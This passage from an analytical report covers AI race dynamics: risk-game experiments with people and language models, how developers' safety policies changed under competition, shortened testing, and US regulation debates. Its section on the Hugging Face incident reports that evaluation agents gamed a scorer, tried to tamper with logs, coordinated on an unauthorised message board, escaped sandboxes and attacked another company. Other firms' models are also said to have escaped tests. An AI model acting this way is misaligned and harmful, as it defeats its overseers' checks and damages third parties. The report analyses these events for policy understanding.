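### The four-strategy model

To interpret these choices, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies. Three come from Han's earlier model: Always Safe, Always Unsafe and Conditionally Safe, which starts with a Safe move and then copies the rival (tit for tat in game theory). The fourth, Conditionally Antisocial Safe, starts with an Unsafe move and then copies the rival.

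In the simulation, a player using strategy B switches to strategy A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*f*_A − *f*_B))),

where *f* is a strategy's average earnings and *β* is how strongly players respond to differences in earnings. Now and then a player also picks a strategy at random.

If players respond strongly (*β* = 2), Always Unsafe dominates under the 10% cap, Conditionally Antisocial Safe under the 60% cap and Conditionally Safe under the 90% cap. Always Safe never does well, because a rival can beat it with one Unsafe move. The result for the 90% cap depends on a rule that is unrealistic for AI, that only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback. Against an Always Unsafe rival, a Conditionally Safe player stays half a step behind, loses the race and so never faces a setback. Over nine rounds, the loser keeps 16.6 points, while the winner keeps 11.8 on average.

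With these settings the model predicts Unsafe rates of about 99%, 98% and 2%, but people's actual rates were 64%, 56% and 56%. To fit the data, the researchers lowered *β* to 0.01 and made random changes more frequent. A simulated player then adopts a strategy that earns 50 points more with a probability of only 62%. This randomness pulls the predictions towards the middle under every cap. The fitted model correctly predicts the direction of the differences, but it is weak evidence that people use these four strategies, especially since the researchers chose them after seeing how people played.

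### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compares how seven language models and 340 people played the game. Each model played against copies of itself, and the study used 60 records of play per model. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study. The last column shows which factor best predicted an Unsafe move after the first round.

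| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Risk cap |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No clear one |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Risk cap |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Risk cap |

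Some models responded to risk much more than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time under the 10% cap and almost never under the 90% cap. Gemini 3 Flash's share of Unsafe choices fell from 100% to 54%. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time, whatever the risk.

People also played in more varied ways than the models. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to sort the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and found people in all eleven. All of Claude Opus 5's play and 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's fell into just two patterns, both beginning with two Safe moves. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but about half of its play fitted no common pattern, so a similar average does not mean similar behaviour. Some of this contrast is expected, because the human data came from 340 different decision-makers, while 60 records from one model are closer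 to one decision-maker playing repeatedly.

In the models tested for this, changing the instructions to describe a company's executive as very risk-seeking instead of very cautious raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. If a company let an AI agent make such decisions, the agent's instructions could therefore matter more than which model the company used.

The researchers ran races with three to five players only on the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The payoffs change with the number of players, so this comparison can't cleanly test whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. If everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 1 point a round with two players and 0.33 with three, but loses 0.2 with five. Without special instructions,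 GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often in last place (33%) than in the lead (20%). For GPT-5.4-nano, position made almost no difference.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% about expected payoffs. When the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, the story used to present the game changed Qwen's choices if P meant Safe but not if Q did. The seven models in the main comparison may understand the game much better, and developers have since released more capable ones. For now, the results show how particular models respond to particular prompts and are weak evidence of how safe those models are in general.

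### Earlier contest experiments

Every participant in the 2026 experiments had a rival, so neither study can show that competition itself makes players less careful, but an earlier experiment can. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) asked 260 students to guess whether most of the 25 tiles in a grid were yellow or blue. Students could turn over as many tiles as they liked before guessing, but each one took time. Some students could score on every grid, while others scored nothing on a grid if a competitor had already guessed it correctly.

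Students facing a competitor turned over 3.7 fewer tiles per grid, and their accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. In another version, students had to solve a sum before turning over each tile, so they could have kept up by working faster. Those facing a competitor didn't solve the sums any faster, and they again turned over fewer tiles and made more mistakes. These results are better evidence than the exploratory findings of 2026 because a journal had approved the hypotheses and analysis before the researchers collected the data.

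Studies differ on whether competitors take more risks when they fall behind. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships. Weightlifters must announce the weight they will attempt, which shows how much risk they intend to take. Athletes in sixth place announced 1.8 kg more than when they were in first place, but risk-taking fell among those ranked lower, probably because they had little chance of catching up. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments*, a study of professional teams, did not find the extra risk-taking that theory predicts for those behind.

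Patent-race experiments measure how much players invest, which is different from how much risk they take. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) found that players invested most when level and least when behind. In *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002), leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind. A company that has fallen behind might therefore cut its research budget and still release a risky product.

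Together these studies suggest that a competitor close behind is more likely to gamble than one far behind. Fernández Domingos and Han's game could hardly have shown this difference, because a player can lose at most half a step per round and a single lucky win makes up for all the losses.

### What carries over to companies and states

Participants received only £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of at most £5. With so little to lose, some may have chosen Unsafe just to make the game more exciting. The weightlifters had medals and careers at stake, and their risk-taking also changed with their rank, which suggests that such effects are not limited to small prizes. But company managers may behave differently because they have months to think, can consult advisers and could face lawsuits.

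In the 2026 game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. Suppose instead that one player's setback also wiped out the other's earnings. With each player's risk capped at 60%, two players who always chose Unsafe would both escape a setback only 16% of the time, and would keep an average of 11 points each instead of 27. If only one of them switched to Safe, that player would keep only about 2 points, because the rival would win and could still wipe out both players' earnings. Sharing the risk would therefore make the outcome of both choosing Unsafe much worse without giving either player a reason to stop first. People might be more careful if they knew they could hurt others, but the experiment did not test this or include victims outside the race.

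Players could also see each other's moves and accumulated risk after every round, whereas a developer can see when a rival releases a model but usually not which tests the rival skipped. If developers copy each other as the players did, they may be copying what they assume their rivals are doing.

The players could not communicate or make agreements, but companies and governments can. In experiments with other social dilemmas, people usually cooperate more when they can talk first, so rivals who can negotiate may choose Unsafe less often than these players did. But cooperation may not last. Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 patent-race experiment by Silipo in which players who started level often chose to cooperate at first, then stopped as they approached the finish. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend more transparency, monitoring and commitments to safety, but their experiment tested none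 of these.

Players can talk to each other in role-playing games such as Intelligence Rising, which researchers began developing in 2018. They sit around a table and act out possible futures of AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that six years of these games support the fear that competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. This evidence is limited because *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws its lessons from the views of the game's three senior facilitators, and one purpose of the game is to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI. The game's results may therefore partly reflect what its designers already believed.

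Tiokhin and Derex found that people check less when someone else might get there first, and of the experimental findings, this one applies best to companies. A developer deciding whether to run another month of tests faces much the same choice, although it must also consider its reputation and the law. The experiments are less informative about states. A player who lost the 2026 race missed a £2 prize but had nothing to fear from the winner. A government that expects a rival to use AI against it has a stronger reason to gamble, and experiments with small cash prizes can't measure how much stronger.

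## What competition does to developers' safety commitments

Theoretical models and experiments show how competition could make developers less careful. To show that it did so in a particular case, an outsider would need to know three things: that a developer did less for safety than it had planned or than its staff thought necessary, that a rival influenced the decision, and that the developer would have decided differently without the rival. Public evidence often covers the first, sometimes the second and hardly ever the third. Every developer of frontier models has rivals, so researchers can't compare them with one that has none.

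### What safety costs a developer

Safety work delays a finished model's release by weeks of testing, during which the developer earns nothing from it, and by longer if the tests reveal a problem. It also involves restrictions that make the product less useful, and it uses staff and computing power that could have gone into the next model.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to protect it better against theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes a six-week delay to the release, and adds that Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model. Anthropic had already postponed some launches because its misuse classifiers,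 programs that detect dangerous requests and answers, were not good enough for more capable models. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others.

At the pace of progress between March and November 2026, six weeks of progress adds two or three points on Epoch's capabilities index, enough to change which company is first when the leaders are close. If a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 5%, a six-week delay would cost about $390 million at the company's third-quarter rate. A monopolist would lose that much too. The incentive to race comes only from the customers a company may permanently lose to rivals. Losing 2% of its sales this way would cost Anthropic about $1.4 billion a year.

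Computing power is harder to track from outside. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to that amount and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. This is evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, but it does not show whether the computing power went to projects meant to beat rivals or to serving existing customers.

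### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they call for. All three have considered what to do if other developers are less careful. The main changes in 2025 and 2026 were:

| Date | Developer | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry | They protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them |
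| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | "Shifts in the frontier landscape" |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Its security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Theft by a few employees would hardly affect the risks in question |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its promise to pause on its own; adds commitments that depend on competitors | A collective action problem |
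| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic | States that it may pause even when the policy does not require it | Clarification |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | Shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Some information is too sensitive |

OpenAI attached four conditions to its clause. Before relaxing a requirement, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". These conditions would prevent a silent race to the bottom, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

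Fortune (2025) reported that the same revision made testing for the spread of disinformation voluntary. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets Californian and European legal requirements, also covers harmful manipulation.

Anthropic made the largest change. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training" if its models became too capable for its safety procedures. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces this requirement with plans the company expects to carry out whatever other developers do, and more ambitious industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development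 and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

Three commitments in an appendix depend on what competitors do. The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or that double the pace of AI progress, while the promise to match a competitor's better safeguard isn't limited to these models. The appendix makes no specific commitment for the situation in the last row below.

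| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| It has strong evidence that every close competitor has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
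| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing specific, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this pattern, in which a leader is careful when well ahead and gives up safety when a rival gets close. The missing commitment is also the one most likely to matter, because OpenAI and Google are close behind Anthropic, and Anthropic would rarely have strong evidence about all its competitors' safeguards. The first commitment could become relevant soon, because METR's October estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic is near the policy's threshold, though the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the company has crossed it.

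Anthropic told Business Insider that this revision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Semafor also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both doubted that one company could slow down without help from regulators. Anthropic changed its promise because of what competitors might do, and it concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and careless rivals overtake it, "has not yet arisen".

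Anthropic also made the revision because it had found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid and could not say in advance which tests would show that a model was dangerous. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz considers competitive pressure an oversimplified but not wrong explanation, and reports that many outsiders regard the revision as a broken commitment. The May 2025 change is a weaker example of competitive pressure. It may have made the launch of Claude Opus 4 easier, since it came eight days before the release and Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied the security standard. But Anthropic explained the change by the threats it was guarding against, and no public evidence connects the change to a rival.

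### Cases of shortened testing

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 offers the clearest link between competition with a rival and shortened safety testing. In July, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that staff were invited to the launch party before they knew the results. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had nine days, worked 20-hour days, and could not check their work properly. Its sources said that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, and that a later analysis found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. OpenAI denied cutting corners and stood by its assessment.

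This case comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Staff thought they needed more time, Google's conference reportedly influenced the date, and without the conference OpenAI could have launched a few weeks later without losing much. The evidence comes mostly from unnamed employees, but two newspapers independently reported similar accounts.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient, and its head of safety systems thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. A late report keeps outsiders from checking a model when people start using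 it, but it does not show that the developer skipped tests.

Testing time is an imperfect measure of care. A developer that tests two models a year for 12 weeks each spends as many weeks testing as one that tests eight models a year for three weeks each. If each of the eight is only slightly better than the last, three weeks may be enough, because much of what testers learned about one model still applies to the next. Three weeks would be too little for a model with new abilities, or for problems that take longer to appear. One of the Financial Times' sources said that testers had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months.

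Less frequent testing can even be an improvement. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six, after completing one round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It said the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality work. Judged only by how often Anthropic ran its tests, this change would have looked like a fall in safety.

### The Hugging Face incident

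In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, running many agents at once, each in an isolated computing environment. Within four hours, agents had found a cheat that worked throughout the test, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with its logs. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents helped one another on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

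Hugging Face called the police before it knew who was responsible for the attack, which it disclosed on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models had carried it out (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The immediate damage was limited, but lawsuits and official investigations followed.

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) provides the best evidence of haste. Months before the attack, two employees emailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The newspaper saw these messages, so its account of the exchange does not depend on anyone's memory. The employees said that OpenAI added no safeguards in response.

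OpenAI also missed later warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw models escaping from their sandboxes and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI has since accepted that the earlier signals could have helped it prevent the breach.

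The emails and the missed warnings make it likely that the release schedule contributed to the incident. It is less clear whether the monitoring that the two employees wanted would have caught the message board in time, or why the schedule was so tight. In their reported answer, the executives cited a release date, not a rival, and OpenAI might have wanted to keep its dates because of customers or revenue. These questions cannot be answered from the outside investigation. Its three members spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the agents' behaviour in July, according to METR (2026).

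OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses mostly possible technical causes, including misalignment in training, difficult tasks "without a safe exit" and the coverage of safeguards in internal tests. Haste could have contributed to any of these, but so could ignorance, because nobody had managed a thousand uncooperative agents before.

Some former OpenAI employees criticize the company's priorities. A safety employee who quit thought its fast-paced culture made failures more likely, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes three others who believe the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information.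 These former employees have inside knowledge of the company, but people who resign in protest or lose their jobs are not a representative sample of its staff.

Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models also escaped from tests and attacked other computers. Amodei calls the incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, similar but less severe. Because several companies had such incidents, it is harder to blame only OpenAI's managers. The commercial pressure these companies share could explain the incidents, but their similar training methods and agent tasks could explain them equally well. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, blames weak controls and careless training at OpenAI but thinks other companies are little better. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, includes his remarks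 and quotes OpenAI's reply that it takes every safety concern seriously and has slowed some of its AI development.

### Expert opinion and safety ratings

A survey can show whether specialists consider competition dangerous, but not whether it has already reduced safety. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks in late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

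One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts rated its expected severity over five years at an average of 3.49, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). That put it level with two other risks at the top of the list, "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The experts estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6%) that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.

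With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, the estimate for competition fell by about 10 percentage points to 7%. The estimate for dangerous capabilities also fell by about 10 points, from 21.5% to 12%, so the experts expected the measures to have a larger proportional effect on competition. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

In their comments, experts named race pressure and the advantages of moving first as factors behind the most severe risks. But when all of them chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers. This may be because many people think of competition as a cause of other dangers rather than a danger itself. The survey is not entirely independent of the mathematical models of racing, because Han, who helped build several of them, is one of its many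 co-authors.

The Future of Life Institute, an independent non-profit concerned with extreme risks, grades developers' current practices in its AI Safety Index. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the summer 2025 grades for existential safety, which covers how well companies have prepared to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic got a D and Google DeepMind a D−. OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Zhipu and DeepSeek failed.

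These grades show that preparation was poor across the industry, at least by the institute's standards, but one year's grades cannot show whether it was getting worse. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did better than several companies that were behind them, which is evidence against the idea that the companies furthest ahead must be the least careful. Followers may be neglecting safety to catch up, as some of the models predict, or they may have less money for it. The grades also depend partly on what companies publish, which puts Chinese developers at a disadvantage if they test more than they disclose.

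### Safety as a selling point

Competition can also reward caution. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but thinks the race to the top is a powerful way to counteract it. Investors seemed untroubled by his announcement in November, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. But one day's share price is weak evidence. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some investors may have taken the delay as a sign that its next model was exceptionally powerful.

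A reputation for safety can also be hard to keep. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe developer. Customers cannot easily judge who is right, so appearing careful may benefit a company as much as being careful.

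Developers now publish more information that outsiders can check. Anthropic's policy requires regular risk reports and public safety goals, and in some cases outside reviewers who may publish their criticism. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal the company reached nearly three months early, in October 2026. The company built an automated system to find ways around its protections against biological weapons, and compared the results with those of outsiders it had paid to look for the same weaknesses. This was real safety work done amid intense competition, although the company chose the goal, set the deadline and judged the result itself.

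OpenAI also made a sacrifice after the Hugging Face incident by deciding not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers waited only weeks for a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November. Because the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra followed a public scandal, it is better evidence that reputation matters than that competition alone produces caution.

Chinese developers have started to pay more attention to safety too. Between 2021 and mid-September 2026, only 3.6% of 857 model releases came with a safety report from the developer, or about 31 of them, according to an analysis cited by Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In the following weeks:

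- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including the first independent tests of extreme risks that a major Chinese AI company had released.
- DeepSeek commissioned outsiders to test whether its V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before publishing the model in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its newest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed.

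These companies are behind the American leaders, so some models of racing would have predicted that they would take more risks. Their caution may be preparation for rules they expect rather than a response to the market. Chinese officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life of an AI system, and in September the government added loss of control to the risks in its safety framework. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, because it can then charge for access. Thorbecke doubts that the trend will be enough, but thinks it weakens the American argument that competition with China prevents anyone from slowing down.

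### What developers would do without rivals

Developers would still hurry somewhat without competition, because they have computing contracts to pay for, researchers want to see their work used, and patients and scientists benefit from getting better models sooner. Some failures would happen at any speed, because testers do not yet know what to look for. Missing rules also cause part of what people blame on competition, as the examples of drug companies and airlines suggest.

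Nobody can observe frontier developers without rivals, but competition's effect on Anthropic's caution can be roughly measured by comparing what it would like every company to do with what it is willing to do alone. Amodei would like developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is going to try 14 days. If it would really wait 60 to 90 days under a common rule, competition shortens its checking by 46 to 76 days per model.

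In its policy, Anthropic also recommends more for the industry than it promises to do alone. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that every developer make a strong case that even attackers backed by the most capable states could not steal a model and use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to do ambitious research into that level of security, but does not promise to achieve it.

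Both comparisons probably overstate the effect. A company gives up little by recommending strict rules that do not yet exist, and it might ask for exceptions once they applied. Security against the best-equipped states may also be out of reach for now, even for a developer with no rivals. The 14-day trial does show, however, that competition still leaves Anthropic some room for caution. No law requires those two weeks, and in November the company thought it could spare six.

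## The race as an argument against regulation

A law could make every American developer wait as long between models as Amodei would like. Opponents often argue that such a law would help China. They say it would slow American developers, who would then fall behind Chinese ones, and that this would do the United States more harm than the law would prevent.

Vice President JD Vance made this argument at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, and the United States did not join a declaration on responsible AI supported by more than 60 countries, including China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reports that Vance thought countries would win the AI future with power plants and chip factories, not "hand-wringing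 about safety". In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", Arbel and Tokson report. Cruz later proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse for Unfettered Deregulation* criticises the act as a way to deregulate far more than AI.

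Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has put the third premise most strongly. In June 2026 he considered China getting ahead a bigger risk than unsafe AI or lost jobs (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*). A few days later Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected an emergency moratorium on AI development because China "will overlap us" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*). Johnson wanted guardrails but preferred companies to take the lead on them (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*).

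Politicians in both parties fear falling behind China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that a country behind China on AI would fall behind "everywhere". His warning supports public spending on research at least as well as it supports lighter rules. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, also wants to beat China, but she wants guardrails to protect children and workers too. The main disagreement is therefore about how much a particular rule would reduce the American lead.

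### The fight over state laws

States have passed most American AI laws, so the race argument has mostly served to justify federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Developers complain of a patchwork of state rules. One technology lobbyist, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, said of the race with China that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues from experience with earlier digital technologies that such patchworks are costly and confusing.

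| Date | Proposal or action | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to sue states and withholding some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws | The Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not enacted it |
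| June 2026 | Bipartisan draft bill freezing state laws on AI development for three years | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | The agency asked for public comments |
| September 2026 | Senate draft that overrides state laws but lets Washington block unsafe models | No law yet |
| November 2026 | Plan to revise the FRONTIER Act so that stronger state laws survive | The new Democratic House will take it up in January |

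The Senate vote of 2025 shows that the argument does not always succeed. A trade organisation had called the moratorium important in the race against China, and advertisements had warned against letting China "get the upper hand". Even Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

The administration then tried to act without Congress. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Federal agencies can override state laws only within powers that Congress has given them. But a lawsuit can have an effect before any judge rules on it. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law based mainly on notices to the public, and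 EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits do not fully explain the change, because Colorado's governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024.

People who object only to the patchwork should be willing to accept one strict national law in its place. Two proposals offered that. The June draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have required audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The Senate draft includes a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Someone who rejects both must think that strict rules are harmful even when they are uniform. Trahan's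 plan for the FRONTIER Act instead sets a national minimum and lets states go further, so some of the patchwork would remain.

### What particular rules cost

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter. The leading developers already published safety plans, so the law probably slows them very little. Colorado's original act mainly covered AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Such rules can delay the use of AI in banks and hospitals, which matters if adoption decides the race, but they have little effect on who trains the best model.

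A rule that delays releases shrinks a developer's lead less than one that slows research. Suppose a developer must test each finished model for two extra weeks but can work on the next one in the meantime. Its lead in released models would shrink by two weeks only once, however many models it released. If a rule instead slowed its research by 5%, the lead would shrink by about 18 days every year. At that rate, a seven-month lead would last nearly 12 years if the rival kept up its normal pace. A ban on training new models would eliminate the lead much faster.

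Some rules would help the United States keep its lead. For example, requiring developers to guard model weights better against theft would do so even if it delayed a release. Anyone who takes the race argument seriously therefore has a reason to support strict security rules.

Supporters of lighter rules often point to Europe. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst quoted in Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025), argues that European regulation has held back investment and growth in AI. The AI Act can't explain most of Europe's lag, because its rules for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, when American and Chinese companies were already far ahead. The EU's 2018 data protection law is better evidence. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) estimated that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store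 and halved the number of new ones. Such rules burden small developers most, which is a reason to limit frontier rules to the largest companies, as California does.

*Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that David Sacks estimated the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026. With so small a lead, many minor rules might together do serious damage even if none would alone. But whether a rule is worthwhile depends on how much it changes the chances of losing and of a catastrophe, as well as on how bad each would be. If a rule raised the chance of losing by 0.1 percentage points and lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 1 point, it would be worthwhile unless losing were more than ten times as bad as the catastrophe. Bessent leaves out this comparison when he claims that nothing else would matter.

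### China's rules for its own developers

Chinese developers need more official approval to release a chatbot than American ones do. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must generally pass a security assessment and register their models with the authorities. Their products must also uphold "core socialist values". Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, even though Chinese developers also have far less computing power. This suggests that rules before release do not decide the race.

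This comparison has limits. The Chinese assessments are mainly about political content, which a company can filter without making its model less capable. The rules also exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they slow product releases more than model development. And the government can relax them whenever it thinks they are too burdensome.

*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, maintains that China develops and regulates AI in parallel. A state newspaper has an interest in making this claim, but recent safety tests at Chinese developers and the government's plans for a broader AI law give it some support, though they do not show that China will match every American precaution.

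Bessent, by contrast, said in June that China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead. On this view, a lead gives Washington the power to negotiate rules, and giving it up first would be a mistake. In October he still criticised "alarmism" but favoured safe development and more cooperation with China, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. If both countries required similar tests, neither would fall behind by requiring them.

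### Do safer products sell better?

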